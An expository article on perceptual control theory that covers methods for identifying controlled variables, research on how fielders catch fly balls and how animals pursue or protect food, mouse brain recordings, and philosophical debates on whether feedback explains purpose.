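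The last step is to check what the subject senses. Covering the controlled cursor stopped the subject from controlling it, but covering any or all of the other cursors made no difference.

### Detecting a change of intention

A moving reference makes the stability factor harder to use, because the subject then deliberately varies the controlled variable a great deal. Marken tested this case in a 1983 experiment he called "mind reading". A joystick moved a square and a diamond sideways across a screen, both in the same direction, and a separate random disturbance also acted on each. The subject moved one of the symbols back and forth in any way she liked, and switched to the other whenever she heard a tone. An observer could not tell from the movements which symbol she meant to move.

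Marken's stability factor is the expected variance divided by the observed variance, so 1 means no control and larger values mean more control. The computer calculated it continuously for the square, and the table gives its value at the end of each period between tones. The last column gives the values recorded while a subject moved the joystick without looking at the screen.

| Period | Symbol the subject was to move | Subject IW | Subject RM | Not looking |
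|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square | 1.43 | 1.86 | 0.94 |
| 2 | Diamond | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| 3 | Square | 1.20 | 2.01 | 0.95 |
| 4 | Diamond | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 5 | Square | 1.33 | 1.96 | 0.93 |
| 6 | Diamond | 1.13 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 7 | Square | 1.23 | 1.62 | 1.26 |

For both subjects the values alternate as expected, but they are much smaller than Powers's results, since an S of −4 corresponds to a ratio of 25. The intended movement explains the difference. If control is perfect, the square's position is r and the joystick's is r − d. The observed variance is then var(r), the expected variance is var(r) + 2var(d), and the ratio of expected to observed variance is 1 + 2var(d)/var(r). This ratio is therefore small when a subject moves the square widely, even if she controls it well.

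Marken calculated that the ratio would exceed 1.2 only 5 per cent of the time when the subject was not controlling the square. Yet one of the seven values from the subject who wasn't looking was 1.26. False alarms are probably more common than he calculated, because successive samples of a slow movement are similar and so contain less information than the same number of independent samples.

In a later version with five objects, Marken used a measure that works better when the reference moves, the correlation between each object's position and its own disturbance. The subject moved one object in a pattern of her own, and her actions affected all five. The controlled object goes where she wants, so its position is unrelated to its disturbance. The position of any other object depends on her intended pattern, her corrections for the controlled object's disturbance, and its own disturbance.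 If these three influences vary equally, its position correlates with its own disturbance at about 0.58. Marken's program reliably identified the controlled object by choosing the one whose correlation was closest to zero.

This method relies on the reference changing independently of the disturbance. That assumption is reasonable when the disturbance is random and the run is long, but a person who deliberately gives way when pushed will seem not to be controlling the variable. A later section covers whether this freedom to change the reference makes the theory untestable.

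### Comparing models of rival variables

Sometimes no disturbance that the person can oppose will distinguish between two possible controlled variables. In that case, Marken recommends building a control model for each variable and checking which model behaves more like the person.

A person keeping a cursor level with a moving target beside it might be controlling the vertical distance between the two, or the angle of an imaginary line joining them. Both are zero when the cursor and target are level. But a given vertical gap changes the angle less when the two are further apart horizontally, so someone who controls the angle should track less accurately at wide separations.

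Two people tried the task at five separations of up to 20 centimetres, and both became less accurate as the separation grew. The angle model reproduced 99 per cent of the variation in accuracy across separations, and the distance model 51 per cent. The distance model did as well as the angle model when it responded only to gaps above a threshold that increased with separation, but this required four extra numbers chosen to fit the data. The angle model tracked better than the people did until random noise was added, which required only one extra number. With these additions, the angle model also matched the people's moment-to-moment cursor movements more closely than the distance model did.

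This is good evidence against that particular distance model, but weaker evidence that people control the angle. For small gaps, the angle is nearly proportional to the vertical distance divided by the separation, so the angle model is almost the same as a distance model whose gain falls as the separation grows. People who control distance might well respond less strongly to a gap that is harder to judge.

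A different instruction would better distinguish control of the vertical distance from control of the angle. Suppose the person keeps the cursor 2 centimetres below the target while they are 10 centimetres apart, and the experimenter then doubles the separation. Someone who controls the distance will keep the gap at 2 centimetres, whereas someone who controls the angle will widen it to 4. The change in separation is now a disturbance that the person can oppose, so the ordinary Test applies again.

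### The uncontrolled manifold

Movement scientists have a related method for tasks in which several outputs combine to produce one result. Suppose a person presses with two fingers and aims for a total force of 10 newtons. Many combinations work, such as 5 and 5 or 7 and 3. On a graph of one finger's force against the other's, these combinations form a line, which researchers call the uncontrolled manifold because moving along it leaves the total unchanged. They record many attempts and compare the variation along the line with the variation across it. If the attempts vary mainly along the line, the person is probably stabilising the total force.

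The calculation is close to Powers's. Suppose each finger's force has a variance of 1 across attempts, and the two forces correlate at −0.9. The total force would have a variance of 2 if the fingers were independent, but here its variance is 0.2. The difference between the two forces has a variance of 3.8. The total's expected variance is therefore 10 times its observed variance, so Powers's S would be about −2.2. In the tracking task, the disturbance takes the place of one finger.

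In the tracking task, the disturbance comes from outside the person, so a close match between it and the handle shows that the person is responding to its effects. A balance between the forces of two fingers is weaker evidence, because both fingers belong to the same person. Their forces might balance because she senses the total and corrects it, because her brain divides a planned total between them before she presses, or because the fingers are mechanically connected. The experimenter can distinguish between these explanations by pushing on one finger and seeing whether the other compensates, which amounts to the Test.

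Unlike the Test, the manifold method works with natural variation, so researchers can use it where they cannot apply a disturbance. It also describes how the outputs jointly control the variable, which the Test does not. Both methods require the observer to guess which variable to examine.

### Disturbances and aims that mislead

A disturbance can be too fast to reveal control. In the loop from earlier sections, which has a gain of 30 and an open-loop time constant of 3.1 seconds, S is about −9.8 when the disturbance swings once every five seconds. This is a little beyond the upper end of Powers's range. At two swings a second S is −0.5, and at ten it is −0.02. The subject has the same aim throughout, but an observer who used only the fastest disturbance would conclude that she was not controlling the cursor. A real hand also has delays, and at some speeds its corrections arrive so late that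 they add to the disturbance and make S positive.

A disturbance can also be too strong. If the handle can cancel at most 20 units, a disturbance of 30 moves the cursor by at least 10 however hard the subject tries. A strong disturbance may even change the subject's aim. A driver in a gale may decide to slow down, and a passenger who sees only the falling speed could conclude that the driver isn't controlling it, when in fact the reference has changed. It is safer to start with small, slow disturbances and increase them until control begins to fail, which also shows its limits.

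The hardest case is a person who controls several variables at once. Marken says that people normally do this, even though an observer tests for one variable at a time. People usually have enough separate outputs to control each variable, but when they have to use the same output for two, the result can look like control of a third.

Suppose a subject in the four-cursor task tries to hold both C1 and C2 at zero and gives them equal weight. The handle moves them in opposite directions, so when both are on the same side of zero, moving one closer to zero moves the other further away. With the disturbances of 10 and 4 from the earlier table, she settles with the handle at −3 and both cursors at 7. As the disturbances change, the cursors move up and down but stay level with each other. The Test would therefore identify the difference between C1 and C2 as the controlled variable, with an excellent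 stability factor, although she is trying, and failing, to control each cursor's position.

Covering C2 would expose the mistake. A subject who wanted to keep the cursors level could no longer control anything, while the subject with two aims could then hold C1 at zero. This is another reason to check what a person senses even when the stability factor looks conclusive.

These problems are worse in conversation, where nobody can calculate an expected effect. Marken suggests that a therapist who thinks a client wants to be seen as a good son could tell him he has not been nice to his mother and see whether he becomes defensive. But the client may protest because the remark is false. A partial remedy, used in the coin game, is to try some changes that should not matter if the guess is right. If the client objects just as strongly to a false remark about his driving, his protest about his mother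 is poor evidence that he wants to be seen as a good son.

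## What has the search for controlled variables found in people and animals?

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman proposed that fielders running to catch a high ball watch how fast it climbs in their view, and researchers have disagreed about how people make such catches ever since. The case suits the search for a controlled variable because the rival proposals are precise enough that researchers can calculate what each predicts. But the proposals are hard to tell apart, because on an ordinary flight they all predict a catch and similar running paths.

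### What a fielder might keep constant

Chapman's argument is short if air resistance is left out. Suppose that a ball flies towards the fielder at horizontal speed u and returns to eye height after a time T. After t seconds its height above eye level is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a fielder standing at the landing point, its horizontal distance is u(T − t). Dividing height by distance gives the tangent of the elevation angle α, the angle by which the fielder looks up:

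tan α = gt/2u

The tangent therefore grows at a constant rate until the catch, but not for a fielder in the wrong place. The table shows a ball that flies for 4 seconds at 20 metres a second.

| Fielder | tan α after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands at the landing point | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Stands 10 m too deep | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Stands 10 m too shallow | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.47 |
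| Starts 10 m too deep, runs in at 2.5 m/s | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

The climb slows down when the ball will land in front of the fielder and speeds up when the ball will pass overhead. The runner in the last row arrives with the ball and sees a steady climb all the way. A fielder can therefore get to the ball by running forward whenever the climb slows and backward whenever it speeds up, without knowing where or when the ball will land. This strategy is called optical acceleration cancellation. The controlled variable is the acceleration of tan α, and its reference value is zero.

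Chapman's rule covers only movement towards and away from the ball. McLeod, Reed and Dienes added a separate rule for sideways movement, under which the fielder controls how fast he has to turn to keep looking at the ball. They could not distinguish their simulated fielder's paths from those of real fielders.

McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed a single rule for both directions in 1995. *Navigational strategy used to intercept fly balls under real-world conditions* (Wang, McBeath and Sugar, 2014) explains that, under this rule, the fielder runs so that the ball's image moves up and sideways in a straight line. This linear optical trajectory requires the vertical and horizontal angles to change in a constant ratio. Marken proposes that the fielder controls the velocity of the image. His web page *Comparison of Baseball Catching Models* claims that a simulated fielder who controls optical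 velocity catches many balls that one who cancels optical acceleration misses. However, the result of such a comparison depends on how well the programmer builds the model that does worse.

Alternatively, the fielder may keep nothing about the image constant. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes the argument by Chodosh and colleagues that players such as Willie Mays look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. In the 1954 World Series, Mays turned his back on a deep fly ball, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. Brown University (2010) points out that people remember the catch because fielders so rarely catch a ball this way.

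### Changing the ball's path in mid-flight

Once a real ball is in the air, only the fielder can change how its elevation angle develops, but in virtual reality an experimenter can disturb it too. In *How soccer players head the ball*, McLeod, Reed and colleagues had two experienced amateur footballers wear a headset and try to head a virtual ball launched from almost 20 metres away. On half the trials the ball left its natural curve in mid-flight and flew in a straight line at constant speed, arriving where and when it would have on the original curve.

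When a player and a ball both move steadily towards the same point, the player sees the ball at a constant angle, so the elevation angle stopped rising. This was a large disturbance for a player trying to keep the angle rising, but a player who had already worked out where the ball would come down had no reason to change anything. About 300 milliseconds later both players accelerated forwards, whether they had been running forwards or backwards, and the angle began to rise again. As a result, one player's success rate fell from 75 to 66 per cent and the other's from 74 to 57 per cent, and even on successful trials they met the ball 14.5 centimetres further forward on average.

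In a further experiment, four players could reach the ball by running only sideways, but it suddenly sped up or slowed down after 1.5 seconds. The players backed away from the faster balls and moved towards the slower ones, although neither movement helped. These reactions are hard to explain if people choose a destination early and run to it, but players who keep revising their predictions could react this way. McLeod and colleagues mention the related objection that any feedback strategy that assumes a parabolic flight might produce the same forward run.

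The players in these experiments seem to have controlled the rate at which the elevation angle rose, with a reference that changed during the flight. On the faster balls, the angle was still rising at a decreasing rate, which is all that McLeod's version of the theory requires, but the players brought the rate back down towards what it would have been without the disturbance. This is closer to Marken's proposal than the name "acceleration cancellation" suggests.

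McLeod and colleagues conclude that players remember how the rate has changed so far, because a rate of 25 degrees a second could go with running forward early in a flight and backward late in one. Geometry may explain part of this pattern. If the tangent climbs at a steady 0.5 a second, the angle itself rises at 29 degrees a second near the horizon but at only 14 when the ball is 45 degrees up. A rate of 25 is then too slow at the start and too fast later, even for a player with no memory of the flight.

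Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested three theories with twelve college players, eight from baseball and four from softball. The players ran freely in a 40-by-40-foot space after virtual balls, some of which followed physically impossible paths. According to Brown University, their movements matched acceleration cancelling rather than a straight optical path or a mental model of the trajectory. McLeod also found little support for the straight path among his four players. Most plots of their vertical against horizontal angles were curved, and three of the four produced a straight plot for only one of the three heading positions.

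*Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes a natural disturbance in baseball. Some very high balls spin so much that they speed up horizontally after the top of their flight, and some even trace a loop. Professional fielders waver back and forth under them, as one would expect if the fielders were following an optical variable that usually leads them to the ball but temporarily misleads them on these flights.

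### Helicopters and moving walls

Wang and colleagues, who support the straight optical path account, argue that virtual catches are not fully realistic because headsets have limited resolution and slow displays. They therefore threw real balls to 11 skilled catchers in a gymnasium and projected a field of moving dots onto the wall behind the thrower. The dots moved at 2 or 8 metres a second, while the ball moved sideways at about 4.

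The moving wall bent the fielders' paths, even though it changed only how the ball appeared to move against its background. When the dots moved sideways with the ball, the fielders ran more forward at first and more to the side later. When the dots moved the other way, they did the opposite. This is good evidence that fielders control something they see and judge it partly against the scenery. It is weaker evidence for the straight line in particular, because moving scenery would also mislead a fielder who controlled the ball's sideways angle separately.

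In *Chasin' choppers*, Shaffer, Marken and colleagues (2013) had people chase toy helicopters, whose unpredictable flights affect the candidate variables differently. The team included a proponent of the straight path and the proponent of velocity control. They ruled out optical acceleration by modelling the pursuits. The velocity model best matched the pursuers' movements over the ground, while a model built from several straight segments best matched the helicopter's path in the pursuer's view. Shaffer and colleagues recommended further experiments to choose between the two models. Wang and colleagues cite the study only as support for straight segments, which overstates the evidence for them. A model that may start a new segment after every sharp turn is very flexible, since enough short lines will follow almost any curve.

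The conflict between the helicopter and virtual-ball results is less direct than it may seem, because Chapman's derivation assumes that the target is falling freely, and a helicopter isn't. People may control optical acceleration for balls and something else for helicopters. Or they may control a velocity in both cases, which for an ordinary ball would look much like cancelling acceleration. In 2018, *No free lunch in ball catching* described researchers as still divided between Chapman's strategy, the straight path and optimal control.

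### A test with altered gravity

The most serious recent challenge to acceleration cancelling comes from Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*. Their simulated fielder combines what he sees with two things he is assumed to know, the strength of gravity and the size of the ball. At the moment of launch, the time left before the ball returns to eye height is:

T = 2s·α′/(g·θ)

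Here s is the ball's diameter, θ is the angle it spans in the fielder's view and α′ is how fast the elevation angle is rising. The fielder uses this time to work out where the ball will land relative to himself. He recalculates the time and the landing place as he runs, and adjusts his speed to cover the remaining distance in the remaining time.

At normal gravity this model's paths are almost indistinguishable from those of an acceleration canceller, so Aguado and López-Moliner varied gravity. They excluded one of twelve participants because of noisy eye-tracking data. The other eleven each completed 900 virtual trials with a football launched 40 metres away. Gravity and ball size were each normal, 10 per cent above normal or 10 per cent below. The ball landed 3 metres from where the participant started, in one of ten directions. It vanished after 90 per cent of its flight, and participants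 got no feedback on how they had done.

If the flight time and the horizontal path stay the same, 10 per cent more gravity makes tan α and its acceleration 10 per cent larger at every moment, but an acceleration of zero stays zero. A fielder who cancels this acceleration would therefore behave as if his gain had gone up slightly, running in a little faster for short balls and back a little faster for long ones.

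In stronger gravity, the participants' paths instead shifted away from the ball, whether it was going to land in front of them or behind. This fits the predictive model if people partly assume normal gravity, because they then expect the ball to stay up too long and carry too far. The best fit gave Earth's gravity a weight of 19 per cent and the simulated gravity 81 per cent. For a 3.5-second flight in the stronger gravity, that weighting makes the first estimate of the flight time about 0.06 seconds too long, and the ball seems to be heading for a point about 70 centimetres too far back.

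Aguado and López-Moliner gave the acceleration model extra adjustable parameters, and it still couldn't reproduce this pattern. The pattern is better evidence than the overall fit, since both models fit well overall. The predictive model explained 98 per cent of the variation in running speed both sideways and in depth, and the acceleration model explained 94 per cent sideways and 96 per cent in depth. The predictive model also had failures. It missed the effect of gravity on sideways running, and the participants' estimates of when the ball would arrive implied a much heavier reliance on Earth's gravity, about 50 per cent. Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that people rely more on prior knowledge once the ball is out of sight.

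Their comparison did not include a fielder who controls optical velocity, the speed at which the ball's image climbs. Stronger gravity increases that speed, so a fielder with a fixed reference for it would also back away from both short and long balls. He should do the same when the flight is longer at normal gravity, but Aguado and López-Moliner report that gravity was the main influence on the paths. That counts against the simplest version of velocity control, though fitting the model to their data would be a better test.

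They contrast their account with strategies that cancel an error. Yet their simulated fielder also runs in a closed loop. His running changes what he sees, which changes the predicted landing point, and he keeps moving until the predicted gap is gone. In control terms, that gap is the controlled variable and its reference is zero. If they are right, earlier researchers identified the wrong perception, but the fielder still controls one. Only the account in which he looks once and then runs to a fixed destination has no controlled variable during the run, and the mid-flight experiments are strong evidence against it.

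A 2025 review, *Computational elements of natural vision*, questions whether a list of competing rules is the right kind of explanation, since such a list doesn't explain how people would switch between the rules. It points to a model that uses optimal feedback control to derive the movements of catching from the costs and uncertainties of the task.

### Animals that protect food or chase it

A rat that is eating will turn and step away when another rat comes to steal its food. In papers from 2011 and 2012, Heather Bell, Sergio Pellis and their colleagues at the University of Lethbridge argued that the rat dodges to keep a preferred distance between itself and the robber. Researchers had previously treated the dodge as an action pattern triggered by the robber's approach.

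The two explanations differ about what happens after the dodge begins. If the dodge is a fixed movement, it should run its course whatever the robber does next, so the dodges should resemble each other and the gap between the animals should vary with the robber's behaviour. If the rat controls the distance, the dodge should change as the robber speeds up, slows down or comes round the other side, and the gap should vary less. Films of the encounters supported the explanation that the rat controls the distance. Bell and colleagues found the same rule in field crickets, which have six legs and a very different nervous system, so the constancy is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of how rats turn.

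The Test is harder to apply here, however, because the robber is also a live animal with its own aim. Both animals affect the distance, so a robber that hangs back after a failed attempt would also help to keep it steady. If an experimenter moved a dummy robber along a set path instead, the disturbance would be known, and one could calculate how much the distance should have changed if the victim had stood still.

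Some evidence about pursuit comes from studies of predatory insects by researchers with no special interest in Powers's theory. *Interception by two predatory fly species* explains how the flies catch moving prey by proportional navigation, a rule also used in guided missiles. The fly turns at a rate proportional to how fast the line of sight to its prey is rotating. When the rotation stops, fly and prey are on a collision course. The rotation of the line of sight acts as the controlled variable, with a reference value of zero, and the fly does not need to estimate where the two will meet.

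### Signals in the mouse brain

Yin's laboratory at Duke University has looked for the parts of a control loop inside the brain. In 2015 Barter, Yin and colleagues used wireless electrodes to record from the substantia nigra pars reticulata of mice while a video system tracked the animals' movements. The basal ganglia send signals to other parts of the brain through this region. The firing rate of most of the recorded neurons followed the position of the mouse's head, either from side to side or up and down. The rate stayed steady while the mouse held its posture and changed when it moved.

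From these measurements, Yin's group proposed that the firing rates serve as reference values for lower-level position controllers, so that the basal ganglia move the head by changing the position that those controllers maintain. Powers described this arrangement of levels, but the recordings also fit others. When control is good, the sensed position stays close to the reference position, so a neuron carrying either signal would correlate almost equally well with head position. A disturbance, such as a push to the mouse's head, could distinguish the two signals, because a signal of sensed position should change at once while a reference signal should stay the same.

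A later experiment comes closer to identifying a controlled variable. Kim, Yin and colleagues (2019) trained mice to follow a moving target for a reward and recorded from the striatum, which receives much of the input to the basal ganglia. The activity of one class of cells, the fast-spiking interneurons, varied with the distance between mouse and target. These interneurons contact the projection neurons, whose activity varied with the mouse's own speed. Yin's group inferred that the circuit converts distance into speed, as a controller of distance would have to do.

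They also raised and lowered the interneurons' activity, and both changes disrupted the pursuit and altered the distance the mice kept. This shows that the cells matter for following the target, which correlation alone could not show, but not whether they signal the distance itself or the error. If the preferred distance never changes, the two differ only by a constant and perhaps a sign. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to get the mouse to follow at a different distance.

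### Models of one person's tracking

Bourbon and Powers compared a control model with a stimulus–response model and a third model, which they called cognitive. In this model, the person learns the target's movements during practice and replays them as commands to the hand. The table gives the correlation between each model's handle movements and the person's. Bourbon and Powers fitted the models only in the first condition.

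| Condition | Stimulus–response | Cognitive | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant target speed | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.989 |
| Variable target speed | 0.989 | 0.230 | 0.981 |
| Variable speed and hidden disturbance | 0.296 | 0.119 | 0.996 |

The stimulus–response model was slightly ahead in the second condition, so the disturbance accounts for its failure. The cognitive model failed as soon as the target became unpredictable. Few cognitive psychologists would accept that model as their own, since it keeps replaying the old pattern even though the person can see that the target has changed. Bourbon and Powers built both losing models themselves. They invited critics to supply better ones and argued that a planner who keeps comparing the plan with what he sees has become a control system. That is a fair point about continuous correction, but it also means that their experiment tested only planning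 without feedback.

The correlation of 0.996 is less impressive than it looks, because any controller with a high enough gain would have scored well. The person's handle movements correlated with the disturbance itself at −0.992. The small remaining errors reveal more about the individual, and the model matched those less closely, with a correlation of 0.969 between its cursor and the person's.

A failure of the model was at least as informative. In a note printed with the article, Powers recalls an experiment in which he and Marken secretly reversed the connection between handle and cursor. For about 0.4 seconds, both the person and the model pushed the cursor away from the target faster and faster, because their corrections now made the error worse. The person then recovered, but the model did not. Powers and Marken added a second level that reversed the direction of the response whenever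 it detected a runaway, and the model again behaved like the person. The match during the first 0.4 seconds supports the basic loop, since a person who anticipated the reversal would not have pushed the cursor away from the target. The second level needs its own tests, because it was added to fix a failure already observed.

If the numbers in a control model describe a person, they should differ between people and stay much the same for each person over time. Bourbon and Powers mention predictions that were about as accurate after a year. Mansell and colleagues later examined this with 20 adults, who each tracked a moving target in two blocks of fifteen one-minute trials and a third block a week later. They fitted a model to each person's first block and used it to simulate the other two. The fitted values, including reference, gain and delay, differed clearly between people and were consistent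 across blocks, with reliability coefficients between 0.88 and 0.98. Each person's own model also simulated their tracking better than models fitted to other people did.

This is a harder test than a high correlation, because a generic controller could not pass it. But reliable differences in gain and delay would appear in many models of tracking, including ones from ordinary control engineering. The result shows that the model can measure something stable about an individual, but not that rival models would measure it less well.

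### Independence and reach

Most research on catching is by people who do not work within perceptual control theory. They speak of optical strategies or servo mechanisms, and several would probably reject Powers's stronger claims about psychology. But they have followed his modest rule of listing candidate variables, disturbing them and watching for corrections. Several laboratories have found that people correct their running when the ball's image changes unexpectedly. They have not agreed on which variable people control, and even the leading candidate of 2010 does poorly in tests with helicopters and altered gravity.

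The tracking models and the interpretation of the mouse recordings come mainly from the theory's supporters, and the studies often had few participants. Engineers have studied tracking independently, but they seldom try to identify which of several perceptions a person is controlling. The best candidates so far are all distances, angles and speeds that change within seconds and that an experimenter can disturb and measure as they change, and there is nothing comparable for a variable such as being seen as a good son.

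Fielders also have to judge whether they can reach a ball, and the proposed controlled variables may not explain how they do it. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, asked whether fielders make this judgement using the same optical acceleration that is supposed to guide their running, and concluded that they do not. The rule tells a fielder which way to go but doesn't take into account how fast he can run. If a ball will come down in 4 seconds at a point 40 metres away, he needs to average 10 metres a second, which may be faster than he can run. Aguado and López-Moliner think that a predicted distance and time would explain why players often know almost at once that they won't get there. A fielder who only cancelled acceleration would find out when he was already running flat out and the ball's image was still speeding up.

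## Does naming the controlled variable explain a purpose?

A fielder asked why he is running will say that he wants to catch the ball, and won't mention optical acceleration. Researchers who knew which variable he controls could predict his path, but they might not have explained his purpose. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1940s about whether feedback can explain purpose at all.

### Purpose as negative feedback

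Scientists had come to distrust purpose because it seemed to require a final cause, a future event that brings about present ones. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to keep the concept of purpose without the final cause. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

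Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behaviour by successive divisions. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, unlike a thrown stone, which gets its energy from the thrower. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in itself, but a clock is not, because it runs in an orderly way towards no final condition, and neither is a gun, because it can be fired at random. Purposeful behaviour is also "teleological" if signals from the goal correct it along the way.

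On this definition, the error controls teleological behaviour. The error is the difference between the object's present state and the final state the observer takes to be its purpose. This difference exists during the action, so nothing in the future has to cause the behaviour, and the behaviour can be as deterministic as any other.

They cite patients with cerebellar damage as evidence that this describes the nervous system and not just an observer's way of talking. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. A machine that overcorrects its errors misses its target in the same way.

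Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but their classification includes purposeful behaviour without it. Their example is a snake's strike, which is probably too fast for the snake's eyes to correct. The two claims are consistent only if a signal from the goal at any time counts as negative feedback. The sight of the frog before the strike would then count, even though a single look before an action is not control by error.

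### Thermostats and missing mice

Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised the definitions one by one. He pointed out, for example, that under them a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move, and that they leave "correlation" undefined. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their paper.

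Two objections associated with Taylor and a later critic, Israel Scheffler, have outlasted the dispute over wording. The first is that a thermostat works by negative feedback but seems to have no purposes. The second is that people and animals can seek things that do not exist.

The 1943 definition has a serious problem when the object sought is missing. In an example of Scheffler's, a cat crouches at an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse. Because there is no mouse, the cat receives no signals from one and cannot reach any correlation in space with one.

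Control theorists answer that the goal is a present reference value, not a future event or an external object. In 1978 Powers gave "purpose" as another name for a reference signal that an organism sets for itself. Perry had come close to this idea in 1917 in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, where he defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation.

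Yin gives the example of a thermostat set to 25 degrees in a room at 10. The setting represents a future state of the room, but it is a present property of the device. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* makes a similar point about people looking for misplaced car keys, who are guided by past experience and not by a future event. Tugby, in *Teleology*, adds that the outcome mentioned in such an explanation may never occur. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, so the explanation cannot depend on a future cause.

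The tracking task shows that a person can have a purpose even when she completely fails to achieve it. When someone unplugs the handle, the subject pushes it much further than usual. The cursor never reaches zero, but she is plainly trying to bring it there. The reference value and the error account for her effort, so the explanation does not require a successful outcome.

This answer works well for a cursor because the reference is another value of something the subject already sees. It is less complete for a person who looks for the fountain of youth. She has never perceived it, so her reference cannot be a stored copy of an earlier perception. Something in her must stand for that fountain and not for some other imaginary thing. A control diagram includes a reference signal, but it doesn't explain how that signal comes to stand for one missing object and not another.

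An unsuccessful search is also hard to investigate with the Test, because the variable never gets near its reference value and so nothing stays steady. An observer can instead offer the searcher various objects and see which of them ends the search. If she keeps looking after he hands her a bicycle key but stops when he hands her the car keys, he learns something about her reference. If she is searching for an imaginary object, he can offer only imitations, and her responses show what she would mistake for it.

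The objection about thermostats is partly a dispute about words. Yin accepts that the thermostat is a teleological machine, but says that the preferred temperature belongs to the user who sets it, whereas an organism's reference values are its own. Two cases make this distinction less clear. A refrigerator does not acquire a preference when its manufacturer fixes the temperature so that no user can change it. And a subject in a tracking experiment takes her reference from the experimenter's instructions, but aiming at the mark is still her purpose.

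Tugby cautiously counts thermostats as goal-directed systems, but he does not take every goal-directed system to be a purposeful agent. This seems a better way to handle the objection, because control theory can explain how a system is directed towards a value without showing that the system has wishes or reasons. Powers calls any natural reference signal a "purpose", which makes this distinction easy to miss.

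### Laws, criteria and mental states

Philosophers not committed to control theory also tried to define goal-directed behaviour. Ernest Nagel proposed two criteria. Behaviour has plasticity if the system can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points. It has persistence if the system changes what it does to compensate for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. According to Tugby, Nagel wanted to show that scientists could in principle replace talk of goals with talk of mechanisms.

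A pendulum seems to meet both criteria, since it returns to rest from either side after any push. Nagel excluded it by also requiring that the variables that compensate for each other be independent, so that the value of one does not fix the value of the other at the same moment. In a pendulum, the displacement fixes the restoring force. In the tracking task, any handle position can occur with any disturbance, and covering the cursor stops the compensation while the disturbance continues. Nagel's condition therefore excludes much the same systems as the last check in the Test, which is to stop the system from sensing the variable.

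Persistence also helps separate goals from mere effects. Tugby quotes Edward Feser's remark that the DNA of bears makes them furry, and thereby good mascots for football teams, but biologists count only the fur as something the DNA is directed at. Similarly, when a driver presses the pedal, she both restores her speed and burns fuel. A driver who controls her speed lets her fuel consumption rise and fall with the hills, so only the speed meets Nagel's criterion. This test suits behaviour better than DNA, which doesn't compensate from moment to moment.

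Charles Taylor argued instead, in his 1964 book *The Explanation of Behaviour*, that purposive behaviour follows teleological laws, in which an action occurs because the goal requires it in that situation. Such a law doesn't have to mention any particular stimulus.

The solved loop contains a law of this form. At high gain, the output comes close to (r − d)/F, the output required to bring p to r. In the cursor example, the subject's output is within about 3 per cent of what the goal requires.

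Taylor thought that behaviour was truly purposive only if such teleological laws were basic, with no non-teleological law explaining them. In the tracking task, a non-teleological law relates the output to the error, and the teleological law follows from it when the gain is high and the disturbance is slow. When the disturbance is fast, the handle falls well short of what the goal requires, as the underlying equations predict. Tracking a cursor would therefore not be purposive by Taylor's standard. People obviously do it on purpose, so the standard is probably too strict, but his description of the pattern is good.

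Others found uses for the description without accepting the whole theory. *Explanation, teleology, and operant behaviorism* (1976) argues that the description gives limited support to Skinner's claim that operant behaviour, which depends on its consequences, is the field of purpose. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett based a general theory of goals on Taylor's book, with beliefs and desires as a special case. On his view, the concepts of belief and desire apply strongly to people and apes and less strongly to monkeys, while simpler animals have only weaker analogues of beliefs and desires.

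Andrew Woodfield argued in *Teleology* (1976) that having a goal requires more than a pattern of behaviour. His central case is an agent that acts because it wants something and believes that the action will help. In his view, other systems have goals only if they have inner states sufficiently similar to wants and beliefs.

A control loop has part of this structure. The reference value resembles a want, and the perceived value resembles a belief about how things are. But the simple loop has nothing that resembles a belief about which action will help, because its output already has the right sign. Powers and Marken therefore had to add a second level to their model before it could cope with a reversed handle. The second level is closer to what Woodfield requires, although a device that switches direction whenever an error keeps growing still falls far short of having beliefs.

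If Woodfield is right, passing the Test does not establish that a system has a purpose in the full sense. But when other evidence shows that an animal or person wants something, the Test can help identify what they want.

### Control as a causal claim

Both the cyberneticists and Powers sometimes contrast purpose with causation. Rosenblueth and colleagues call purposefulness "quite independent of causality" and recommend studying it without getting into causal problems. Yet they define teleological behaviour as behaviour that the error controls, which implies that the error affects the behaviour.

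The contrast is hard to maintain on James Woodward's interventionist account of causation. As Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, summarises it, interventions on a cause change its effect, whereas interventions on a mere correlate do not. The claim can be true even if nobody ever intervenes. To say that a driver controls her speed is to make several claims of this kind:

- If a hill slowed the car, she would press the pedal further.
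- If she could not perceive her speed, the pedal would stop following the hills.
- If the pedal came loose, the speed would follow the hills.
- If she chose 50 miles an hour, the car would settle near 50.

Naming the controlled variable is therefore a compact way to state a set of causal relations. Unlike naming a stimulus, it covers many possible causes, including some that nobody has observed. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, also uses a causal criterion, defining an agent as, roughly, a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects.

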